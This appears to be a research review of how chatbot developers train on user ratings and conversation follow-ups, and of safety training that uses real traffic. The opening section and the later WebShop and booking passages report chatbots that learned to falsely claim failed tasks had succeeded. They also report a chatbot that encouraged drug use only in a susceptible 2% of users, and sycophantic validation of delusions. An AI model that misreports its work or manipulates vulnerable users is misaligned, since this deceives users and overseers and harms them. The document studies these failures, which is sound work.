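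In one set of conversations, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The simulated users could not see the tool and tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the failure. During training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong. Even careful users may reward a false report of success if they can't see what the system did.

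Another set concerned people tempted by harmful behaviour such as drug use. When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users susceptible and gave the rest more sensible preferences. The chatbot learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving the others appropriate advice. This would hardly show up in averages over all users or in a manual check of a few dozen conversations.

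Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to filter out bad conversations before training worked somewhat better, though the chatbot sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

These results show what can happen but give little indication of how often it does. The researchers concede that their simulated ratings don't represent real ones in every setting, and that one of their four scenarios is unrealistic. They also made susceptible users easy to identify by generating background information that implied the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which real users rarely provide. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might still pick up similar cues. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some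 cases, although it had no evidence of a general effect.

### The case for using ratings

Despite these problems, developers have good reasons to want users' ratings. The usual alternative is to have paid annotators judge responses, but they are not the product's intended users. InstructGPT's labellers had to guess what customers wanted. Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, so RLHF optimises for what researchers think users want. An annotator can check whether a condolence message is grammatical and polite, but only the person who asked for it knows whether it suits the family receiving it.

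Ratings can also predict how the public will receive a new model. Han and colleagues ran their classifier on answers from ten successive versions of Meta's chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. Its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had measured in live tests, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. None of the ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, so this was an easier test than predicting the behaviour of a model trained to score well on the classifier. But the classifier also ranked the three experimental versions correctly.

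The classifier predicted hearts well, but that doesn't answer the objection about accuracy, because hearts mostly measured warmth. Han and colleagues recommend using the classifier to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They warn that, used alone, it would give too much weight to a positive tone. OpenAI's experience supports the warning, since the company had favourable user data but no sycophancy test.

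Negative ratings may be more useful than positive ones. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer can investigate the conversation without rewarding the model for doing the opposite. If a hundred people give a thumbs-down to answers about the same tax form, staff can check the rules in an authoritative source and correct the model. This avoids most of the problem with flattery, but it will miss errors that users like.

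Modest weights also seem to do limited damage. Meta's version with a weight of 0.1 received more hearts, lost a little helpfulness, and didn't repeat its goodbyes the way the other version did. This may be a good tradeoff for a company that wants a friendlier chatbot. It is much weaker evidence that ratings make a model more capable, because neither version trained on hearts improved on the helpfulness measure, and the more strongly trained one got worse.

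### What has changed since

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and hallucination, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. For training, it said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

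Whether that last change helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Counting return visits could favour the same behaviour, since people came back more often to HH and participants in the experiments were more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot. Frequent use isn't a reliable sign of benefit either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have been a result of their difficulties as much as a cause.

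There is some evidence that the models have improved. GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. In October, the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

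Some users found the new model cold. OpenAI responded by letting people choose among personalities, such as "candid" or "friendly", which moves part of the decision from training to a setting. In the same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that in a December memo, Altman moved resources from other projects to improving ChatGPT.

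Press reports also suggest that OpenAI kept training on user signals. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that engineers used them in later updates because GPT-4o had been so popular, despite warnings from some staff that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. The Decoder, a technology news site, relays a report by The Information that engagement metrics were taking priority in post-training, and that ChatGPT had begun to end many answers with several suggestions for what to ask next. At Meta, training on heart reactions had the opposite effect, halving follow-up questions, because people send hearts when they leave. Both changes are understandable given the signal used, but neither has much to do with whether the answer was right. The reports about OpenAI rest on unnamed sources, and the company has not published its current reward weights.

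Researchers have proposed firmer limits on the influence of ratings. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores highly for helpfulness, so that a gain in hearts can't offset a loss in helpfulness. In the essay example, the flattering answer would have to pass a test of accuracy before its popularity counted. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require audits of sycophancy before release, because they doubt that companies will voluntarily reduce a behaviour that customers prefer.

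Some users have remained attached to GPT-4o. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, an estimated 100,000 or so people, still used it every day. Some of them objected that its successor, GPT-5.2, lacked the same rapport, partly because of guardrails OpenAI had added to discourage the relationships they had formed with the older model.

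## Can the text of ordinary conversations teach a model more than style?

Users often explain more in their next message than with a heart or a thumbs-down, because they repeat a request, point out a mistake or ask for something shorter. Such implicit feedback is also more common than ratings. Users of Meta AI gave a heart to about one message in a thousand, while about four utterances in a hundred in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations express dissatisfaction, even by a strict count. Researchers have trained models on such messages in several ways, and some report better scores in mathematics and science as well as in chat. But much of the improvement remains when they repeat the training without the users' words.

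### Two public collections

AI companies don't publish their transcripts, so outside researchers mostly work with WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contain about a million conversations each. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes how each dataset was collected. WildChat's creators offered free access to OpenAI's GPT models to people who agreed to share their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and rank the answers from two anonymous models.

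People used WildChat's chatbot for everyday tasks, while visitors to Chatbot Arena were testing models and so asked more odd or poorly defined questions. WildChat's conversations are also longer and contain more complex instructions. Its answers come from 2023 versions of GPT, while Vicuna-13B, a small open model, took part in 54% of the LMSYS conversations.

Neither collection closely resembles a company's archive. People who know that researchers will publish their chats may leave out private or professional matters. Both collections also contain reactions to models that developers have long since replaced.

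### How much feedback do they contain?

Estimates of how often WildChat users give feedback differ widely. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 messages that users sent after receiving an answer, and rated about 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025, Meta) classed 26.5% of all user messages as renewed attempts with feedback. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang et al., 2024, Microsoft) looked for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, and found at least one in about 12.8% of multi-turn conversations.

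| Study | Messages counted | Dissatisfaction or renewed attempts with feedback | Praise or satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | All user messages | 26.5% | 1.3% |
| Jin and colleagues, recalculated | Follow-ups only | 36% | 1.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | Follow-ups only | 17% | 1% |
| Shi and colleagues | 628,467 utterances in multi-turn conversations | 4.4% | 1.3% |

Jin and colleagues included first requests in their total, which make up 27% of the messages and can't contain feedback on an answer. Leaving them out raises the share of renewed attempts to 36%, about twice the figure from Peng and colleagues.

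The rest of that gap probably comes from differences in how the two groups label messages. Suppose a user asks for a poem about autumn and then writes "add a verse about rain". Jin and colleagues count a message that refines the original request as a renewed attempt with feedback. Peng and colleagues count a message as negative only if it expresses a judgement of the answer, such as pointing out an error, so they would probably label the request for a verse neutral.

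People find even more feedback when they read the conversations themselves. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand, counting rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback, and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. They also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on hand-labelled conversations from both collections, and it detected only 36% of the messages they had marked. Automatic counts may therefore miss much of the feedback a careful reader would notice, although the sample is small.

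Praise is rare in all of the studies, so a model trained on follow-ups will learn mostly from complaints and revisions. In all of them, feedback also becomes more common as a conversation goes on. Jin and colleagues class 83% of user messages after the fifth turn as renewed attempts with feedback.

### Rewriting the failed answer

One way to use a complaint is to produce the answer the user should have received. Jin and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through post-training:

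1. GPT-4o picked out the follow-ups that contained feedback.
2. Llama rewrote its earlier answer with the feedback in view.
3. A separate reward model scored both answers, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that scored below the original. They also filtered the remaining pairs for overall quality.
4. DPO trained Llama to prefer the rewrite, showing it the conversation before the complaint and a short summary of the user's preferences.

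The researchers kept only the users' side of WildChat and had Llama write new assistant messages, to avoid training on OpenAI's outputs. The users' complaints were reactions to ChatGPT's answers, so some may not fit Llama's replacements.

Jin and colleagues also trained a control version on answers that Llama wrote without seeing the earlier answer or the complaint. The table gives scores on held-out WildChat conversations and on two public chat tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. Language models judge the answers in all three.

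| Test | Starting model | Trained on rewrites made without feedback | Trained on rewrites made with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out WildChat conversations, overall | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

The control version achieved about 96% of the gain on the two public tests and 71% of the gain on the WildChat conversations. Both versions were trained on the users' requests, and the complaints added little except on the test of how well answers suited WildChat's own users.

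The filter mattered far more. Training on the rewrites raised the average score on the public tests by 17.7 points with the filter, but by only 3.3 points without it. Much of the improvement therefore depended on the reward model that selected the rewrites, a general-purpose model built by other researchers.

A second method gave a similar result. Llama generated 64 answers to each user request, and a reward model given a summary of that user's past conversations chose the best and worst. This version scored 77.9 on AlpacaEval, compared with 77.0 for a control whose reward model did not use the history, and the two were level on Arena-Hard. The history did raise the personalisation score, from 52.7 to 61.0. Jin and colleagues examined these histories for preferences about level of expertise, amount of detail, tone and structure, which are mostly matters of style, apart from expertise.

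As evidence of better reasoning, the same paper reports that training with rewrites raised Llama's average on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 26.5 to 31.8. But none of the conversations behind this result came from real users, in WildChat or elsewhere. Jin and colleagues say there is no public dataset of people discussing difficult reasoning problems with a model, so they built one from PRM800K, a collection of mathematics solutions in which human annotators had marked each step as right or wrong. They took 10,000 faulty solutions and had a simulated user comment on the faulty step, for instance that step 3 seemed to contain an error.

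The simulated user never supplied the correction, so its feedback resembles what a real user could give, but it always had an annotator's judgement of where the mistake was. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a competition problem usually can't find the first false step in a long solution, and may object to a correct one. The reported comparison is also only with the untrained model, so it doesn't separate the effect of the comments from the effect of extra practice on 10,000 mathematics problems. The experiment shows that a model can learn from comments on a mistake when paid annotators have located it.

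*WildFeedback*, the Microsoft project, used a stronger model, GPT-4, to summarise what each dissatisfied user seemed to want and write a new answer that followed the summary. Pairing each new answer with the original, which served as the rejected one, produced 20,281 preference examples. In three other datasets, each with about 9,000 to 11,500 examples, a smaller model wrote both answers. Shi and colleagues report that models trained on these examples matched users' preferences better. When GPT-4 writes the preferred answers, however, the smaller model also learns from GPT-4's general ability, so it is unclear how much of any improvement came from the users.

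### Training a judge on follow-ups

A rewritten answer helps only with the request it answers. Peng and colleagues used WildChat to train a reward model, which can score answers to requests that aren't in the collection.

A language model sorted users' reactions into five levels: outright rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. The researchers discarded the neutral reactions, which left 186,000 labelled answers. They fine-tuned two versions (4 and 8 billion parameters) of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

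Like thumbs and hearts, these labels apply to single answers, so they don't suit the Bradley-Terry formula. Peng and colleagues instead numbered the four remaining levels from 1 to 4 and trained the model to estimate the probability that a reaction would be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The reward is

R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3).

If the model assigns an answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.05, the answer's reward is 2.60, between the scores for a correction and positive engagement. Every answer gets a score on the same scale, so a developer can compare answers to different questions.

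The scores of the resulting reward model, WildReward, suggest that corrections contain information about accuracy. The hardest level of RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can choose the factually better answer despite misleading length or style. The larger version of WildReward scored 69.7% on it, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight existing reward models. WildReward also led narrowly on a separate test of correctness, with 65.6% against 64.4%. Meta's classifier for hearts was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. The difference makes sense, since people correct a wrong date in words but send hearts when they feel warmly towards the assistant.

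WildReward did less well on RewardBench, a broader test, where it scored 86.0%, below seven of the eight other models. It also trailed the best of the others at predicting human preferences. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because the other reward models use older base models, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Part of WildReward's advantage on facts may therefore come from its own base model, Qwen3.

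Users' reactions also introduced a bias, but correcting it took very few examples. Some users complained when the chatbot rightly refused a request, and their complaints marked those refusals as bad answers. Peng and colleagues found and relabelled 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the dataset. Without this step, the smaller model's accuracy at recognising appropriate refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

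Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had the model write eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, used WildReward to pick the best and worst answer to each, and trained the model on those pairs with DPO. For comparison, they repeated the process with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model.

| Test | What it covers | Starting model | Trained with ArmoRM | Trained with WildReward |
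|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 83.6 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 | Harder mathematics | 49.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 48.0 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 78.7 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | General chat | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
| Arena-Hard | Demanding user requests | 55.7 | 57.7 | 63.5 |

This is the best evidence among these studies that real users' reactions can improve more than style. The model got better at mathematics even though nobody selected the reactions for mathematical content. But the advantage over an ordinary reward model in mathematics was small, at 1.2 points on GSM8K and 2.2 points (about 11 problems) on MATH-500. WildReward did worse than ArmoRM on MMLU-Pro, and its clearest lead was on the two chat tests.

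The prompts came from Infinity Instruct, a public collection of instructions, not from WildChat. Llama wrote all the answers, so the users contributed only through the judge. This kind of training can make a model give its better answers more often, but it doesn't teach it new facts or methods from the conversations.

The scores in this table can't be compared with those of Jin and colleagues. The same untrained Llama model scores 33.1 on AlpacaEval here and 20.9 in their paper, a gap larger than many of the improvements either team reports.

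### Self-distillation from the follow-up

The simplest of the methods needs neither a rewritten answer nor a reward model. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe that models often do better once they have seen the user's objection. They compare a model's behaviour with and without the objection, then train it to behave as if it had known about the objection from the start. They call this self-distillation because the model serves as its own teacher.

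For each word or word fragment in the original answer, the method calculates

A = log( p(token | conversation, follow-up) / p(token | conversation) ).

Both probabilities come from the same model. The prompt for the first includes the user's later message, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. A positive A makes the token more likely in future, and a negative A makes it less likely.

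In the earlier warfarin example, the chatbot called an ordinary dose of ibuprofen "fine". Suppose the model gave "fine" a probability of 0.40 before seeing the user's objection and 0.05 after. Then A is log(0.05/0.40), or about −2.1, and training strongly lowers the word's probability. A word such as "ibuprofen", which any good answer would include, might go from 0.80 to 0.82. Its A is about 0.02, so training hardly changes it. The method can therefore correct the faulty part of an answer and leave the rest largely unchanged.

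It is also largely unaffected by changes of subject. When a user requested an email and then asked for 27 times 4, the values were close to zero throughout the email, because the new question had no bearing on how the email should be written.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on 14,000 conversations from *WildFeedback*. They repeated the training for one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with the same number of random WildChat conversations.

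| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |

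Training on selected conversations slightly improved Qwen3-8B on the hard prompts, which are mainly mathematics and coding tasks, while training on random conversations made it slightly worse. The smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard prompts. Scores for knowledge and reasoning changed by less than a point in every case. Chat and instruction-following improved most consistently, but the results for technical ability are too small and mixed to establish a gain.

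Training the model to imitate the logged answers worked much worse. Ordinary SFT on the assistant's side of the same conversations lowered Qwen3-4B's scores from 37.9 to 18.9 on AlpacaEval, from 9.0 to 3.1 on hard prompts and from 58.1 to 51.2 on MMLU-Pro. Many of the answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and in many respects weaker model, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A company that trained its next model to copy everything its last one told users would risk the same loss.

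Self-distillation doesn't independently check whether the user is right. If the model tends to give in to mistaken corrections, training makes the concession permanent. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### A stronger test of the users' words

Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether the content of feedback adds anything. They collected answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write replacements. In one condition it was given only the user's request, and in the other it was also given the failed answer and the complaint. A third set contained new answers to randomly chosen requests, whether or not the user had complained. The researchers then used SFT to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations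 for each condition.

The table gives the WildChat results on two tests judged by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, while WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users.

| Replacement answers used for training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
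| Random requests, no feedback | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, no feedback | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, with feedback | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Including the complaint helped both models on the short questions but hurt both on the harder requests, where Vicuna ended below its starting score. Mistral still improved greatly on those, but it improved more without the complaint. Most of its gain came from copying GPT-4o-mini, a better model than the ones that had originally answered the users. On WildBench, choosing requests that had gone wrong also worked slightly worse than choosing requests at random.

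Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder requests are already well specified. A complaint often reveals a wish that the user didn't mention at first, such as more detail or a different format. A model trained to anticipate unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. If someone asks for a three-sentence summary and then requests a table, the rewritten answer may contain a table. Training on that answer teaches the model to include a table when a user asks for three sentences.

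These results are less favourable than those of Jin and colleagues, whose rewrites at least matched the control on public tests. A likely reason is that Jin and colleagues removed rewrites that a reward model scored below the original. Preference training also uses the rejected answer, while SFT only imitates the chosen one. In both studies, though, complaints added little or nothing on demanding general requests.

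Rewarding praised answers is also a problem because users sometimes praise a model for going along with requests it should have refused. Liu and colleagues saw this when they read examples, and found that the requests before praise were slightly more toxic on average than random ones. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these requests came from people trying to get round a model's safeguards, who used praise to encourage it to continue. WildChat was more mixed, since the requests that earned praise were also the clearest and most specific. Training that encouraged praised answers and discouraged criticised ones, without using the content of the feedback, lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 24.3 with WildChat and to 21.3 with LMSYS-Chat-1M.

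### When feedback makes a model worse

Two later papers examine why such training sometimes fails. Li, Pan and colleagues argue in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) that one message can contain several lessons that apply to different situations. For example, a user might correct a fact, ask for an analogy about cooking and request an unrelated poem. The correction should affect every future answer to that question, but the analogy suits only some readers, and the request for a poem provides no information about the first answer.

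Their system splits each message into such parts. One small add-on to the model learns the necessary corrections, and a second checks whether an optional change would improve the model's draft. In feedback from WildChat, only about a fifth of the parts were necessary corrections, more than two fifths were optional changes, and the rest gave no usable direction.

With this division, Ministral3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, and lost 0.1 on MMLU-Pro. The IFEval gain depended on examples that taught the second add-on to leave an answer alone. When Li and colleagues removed them, the score dropped from 69.7 to 57.6, about 8 points below the untrained model, because unneeded changes broke instructions that the draft already followed.

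Li and colleagues also measured how useful real feedback is. They called feedback fully usable if it was relevant, specific and actionable, and identified a problem. In WildChat data that Peng and colleagues had already filtered for feedback, 50.4% of tasks had fully usable feedback, compared with 97.0% in a dataset with simulated users. The gap hardly changed when they compared similar tasks. Experiments with simulated users, including the mathematics experiment by Jin and colleagues, therefore probably overstate how much a company could learn from the same number of real conversations.

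*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when training on reactions continues for weeks. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters tried to buy products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts a judge accepted as successful. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed near that level.

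The results were much less stable when a second small model judged success from the shopper's reaction. In three of five runs, the score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night because the judge had counted polite thanks as success. In one case, the model had bought nothing, but the simulated shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave that reaction full marks. One to three such mistakes were enough to ruin a run.

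Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the reaction contained a clear verdict. Four of five runs stayed close to the true-outcome version for two weeks, and one collapsed after learning from a single polite goodbye. The other four later declined too, apparently because they had too few lessons, although those lessons remained accurate. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failed attempts among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score, where −1 would mean that a higher share of failures always went with a lower score.

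Interpreting users' reactions more accurately can't help when the users don't know what happened. In a customer-service simulation, customers couldn't see whether the model had changed their booking correctly. Kongsilp's judge interpreted their thanks accurately, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Similarly, in an earlier booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, users who couldn't see an error rewarded a false report of success.

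The model in the WebShop result learned more than style, since it learned to complete a task, but what it learned was narrow. Before training, it bought something in 19% of the test tasks. After two weeks with the true outcome, it did so in 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. The users were also simulated, and models this small are unusually fragile, so the rate of collapse is weak evidence about larger systems. Whether users can judge the result will probably matter for larger systems too, because no training method can recover information that the user never had.

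### What small open models leave unknown

Open training recipes let researchers test what chat data contribute alongside other sources. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the open recipe for the Tülu 3 models, explains how their developers chose SFT data. They identified skills on which an earlier model lagged, built a separate data mixture for each skill and kept whichever mixture scored best on it. Then they combined the mixtures and added or removed datasets to improve weak areas. In this approach, whether conversations are included depends on how they perform against data written for a particular skill, and a better overall score doesn't show which dataset caused the improvement.

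Kleine Buening and colleagues measured how training on user conversations after the usual SFT affected Olmo 3, a newer open model family. Self-distillation on the 14,000 selected conversations raised the 7-billion-parameter model's scores by 0.9 points on AlpacaEval, 0.4 on IFEval and 0.3 on MMLU-Pro, and left its score on hard prompts unchanged. A version that had also been through DPO gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, 0.2 on IFEval, 0.3 on MMLU-Pro and 0.3 on hard prompts. These are small improvements to models already trained on other instruction data.

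Frontier models might benefit more or less than the models in these experiments, which all have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Many of them started from low scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began at 26.3% on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions with four options each, where guessing gives 25%. A weak model has more room to improve. It also makes more errors that a casual user would notice, so its conversations may contain more useful corrections than a frontier model's.

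Other differences favour the large companies. Their logs contain reactions to their own recent models, whereas the public collections contain complaints about models from 2023. A stronger model may also interpret a vague complaint better. After training on selected conversations, Qwen3-8B improved on every test, while Qwen3-4B did worse on hard prompts. This is consistent with the idea, but it is only one comparison. Companies also have conversations that are rare in public data, such as long coding sessions in which the user runs the program and reports the result.

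The number of users also matters, at least on a small scale. Jin and colleagues compared training on conversations from 1,268 people with training on an equal amount of data from 10 heavy users, and the larger group's data produced the better model. Peng and colleagues found that a reward model was better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. But many companies can find a thousand users, and neither study tested whether the benefit keeps growing with millions of users.

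## How are conversations used in safety training?

Safety teams want users' conversations to help them find faults in a model, rather than to improve its technical ability. A single bad exchange can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, and a large sample shows how common the fault is.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot over several evenings that the neighbours are sending coded messages through the radio. The chatbot agrees that the pattern is suspicious and suggests keeping a log. The user likes this answer, so the developer gets no complaint and perhaps a thumbs-up. The table shows how a typical process would handle this conversation, based on what OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

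| Step | What happens | Who supplies the content |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A classifier flags possible signs of a delusion | The user wrote the messages, and a model picks them out |
| Review | A reviewer confirms that the chatbot encouraged the belief | Staff or another model |
| Written standard | The developer sets out what a good answer does, such as taking the fear seriously without confirming the belief | Policy staff and clinicians |
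| Training examples | Someone writes a good answer, or a grader scores the model's attempts against the standard | Specialists and models, sometimes with the user's messages as the prompt |
| Test | A later model continues this conversation or a similar one | A user or a model supplies the conversation, and usually a model grades the answer |

The user supplies the situation, but a written standard determines the right answer. This avoids a weakness of user ratings, which can reward flattery and penalise valid refusals, but it also makes the result depend heavily on whoever writes the standard.

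### Detection and review

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers, which are versions of Claude prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations during a conversation. Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. For instance, each message in an organised campaign to influence public opinion may look harmless. Anthropic therefore also summarises individual exchanges and examines an account's summaries together.

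Serious cases are so rare that even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages, or 100 per million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A hypothetical classifier that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would find 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones per million messages. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter system would miss too many real cases.

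Privacy limits how many user conversations people can read. When Anthropic compared an automated analysis of Claude conversations with human judgement, its raters read only conversations that users had chosen to share, for example by sending feedback or reporting a bug.

If Anthropic flags a chat for safety review, it may use the chat to train models for its Safeguards team, even if the user has turned training off. Anthropic says the purpose is to detect violations of its usage policy and enforce the policy. This clearly covers training classifiers, but it doesn't give Anthropic general permission to train Claude on the chat. People who intend to misuse a model can easily opt out of training, so without this exception, the classifiers might be trained on few examples of misuse.

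Anthropic responds to some confirmed problems without creating new training data. It may update the reward models it uses in training or just change the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives before each conversation.

### GPT-4: users' requests and flagged errors

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI used real user traffic to teach GPT-4 when to refuse requests and how to avoid false statements.

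Most of the prompts used to train refusals came from production traffic, with users' consent. Human reviewers, GPT-4 and OpenAI's moderation software sorted them into content categories. People then wrote rubrics for judging answers, and a GPT-4 classifier applied them. A rubric might distinguish a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, an answer with disallowed content and a safe answer. During reinforcement learning, the model was rewarded for refusing requests known to be harmful and answering those known to be safe.

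OpenAI added prompts from hired testers, other datasets and its own models. It also had models rewrite harmful requests into acceptable ones that were otherwise as similar as possible. For example, a request for help getting into a stranger's email account might become a question about recovering one's own. Such pairs help prevent a model from refusing everything that sounds suspicious.

After this work, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for disallowed content. It also followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice. These figures cover all the methods combined and compare two different models, so they don't measure how much the users' prompts contributed.

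To reduce false statements, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue, gathered further comparisons from labellers, and used this data to train its reward models. The flags identified possible errors, and the comparisons showed which answers were better.

OpenAI separately addressed a second kind of error, in which a model asked to use only a given text adds something that isn't in it. This didn't require users. GPT-4 answered a prompt, listed the unsupported claims in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked again, up to five times. If the final check found no unsupported claims, OpenAI used the original answer and the rewrite as a preference pair.

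On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements about the world, a problem OpenAI had addressed with answers flagged by users. It scored 29 points higher at staying within a given text, for which OpenAI had used synthetic examples made by a model. The second result shows that a large gain in accuracy is possible without user flags, but it doesn't prove that synthetic data work better, because the tasks differ. The test for false statements also drew on answers that had been flagged as untrue, so it measured progress on errors that someone had already noticed.

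### OpenAI's work on conversations about distress

After launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had sometimes failed in sensitive conversations and said it was working to strengthen them in long conversations. On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

OpenAI used real conversations, among other sources, to find where problems arose. It then wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of each problem and to good and bad responses. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers, rated the models' answers or advised on the approach. OpenAI used the taxonomies to teach the model and track its behaviour. It did not say whether the training prompts included users' own messages.

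| Measure | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired answers in real traffic, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers in expert review, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
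| Automated test: share of acceptable answers, August and October versions of GPT-5 | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

Of the 700 million users that OpenAI reported in August 2025, 0.15% would be about a million people. A company needs a large sample of real conversations to estimate such a figure, because even expert clinicians can't know how often people raise suicide with a chatbot. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change considerably as its methods improve.

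The automated test shows the largest improvement, but its design exaggerates the gain. OpenAI built such tests around cases where its existing models gave poor answers, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A new model of equal ability would probably score higher on those cases, because they were selected for the older models' failures. The training and the test also used the same taxonomies to define good behaviour.

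The expert review was somewhat more independent. Clinicians compared more than 1,800 answers, including some in difficult conversations, and found a smaller improvement. But they belonged to a network that had helped shape the desired behaviour, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Together, the results are good evidence that the update changed the model's behaviour in the intended direction, but the size of the change is less certain.

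Broader knowledge did not appear to improve. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the share of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%.

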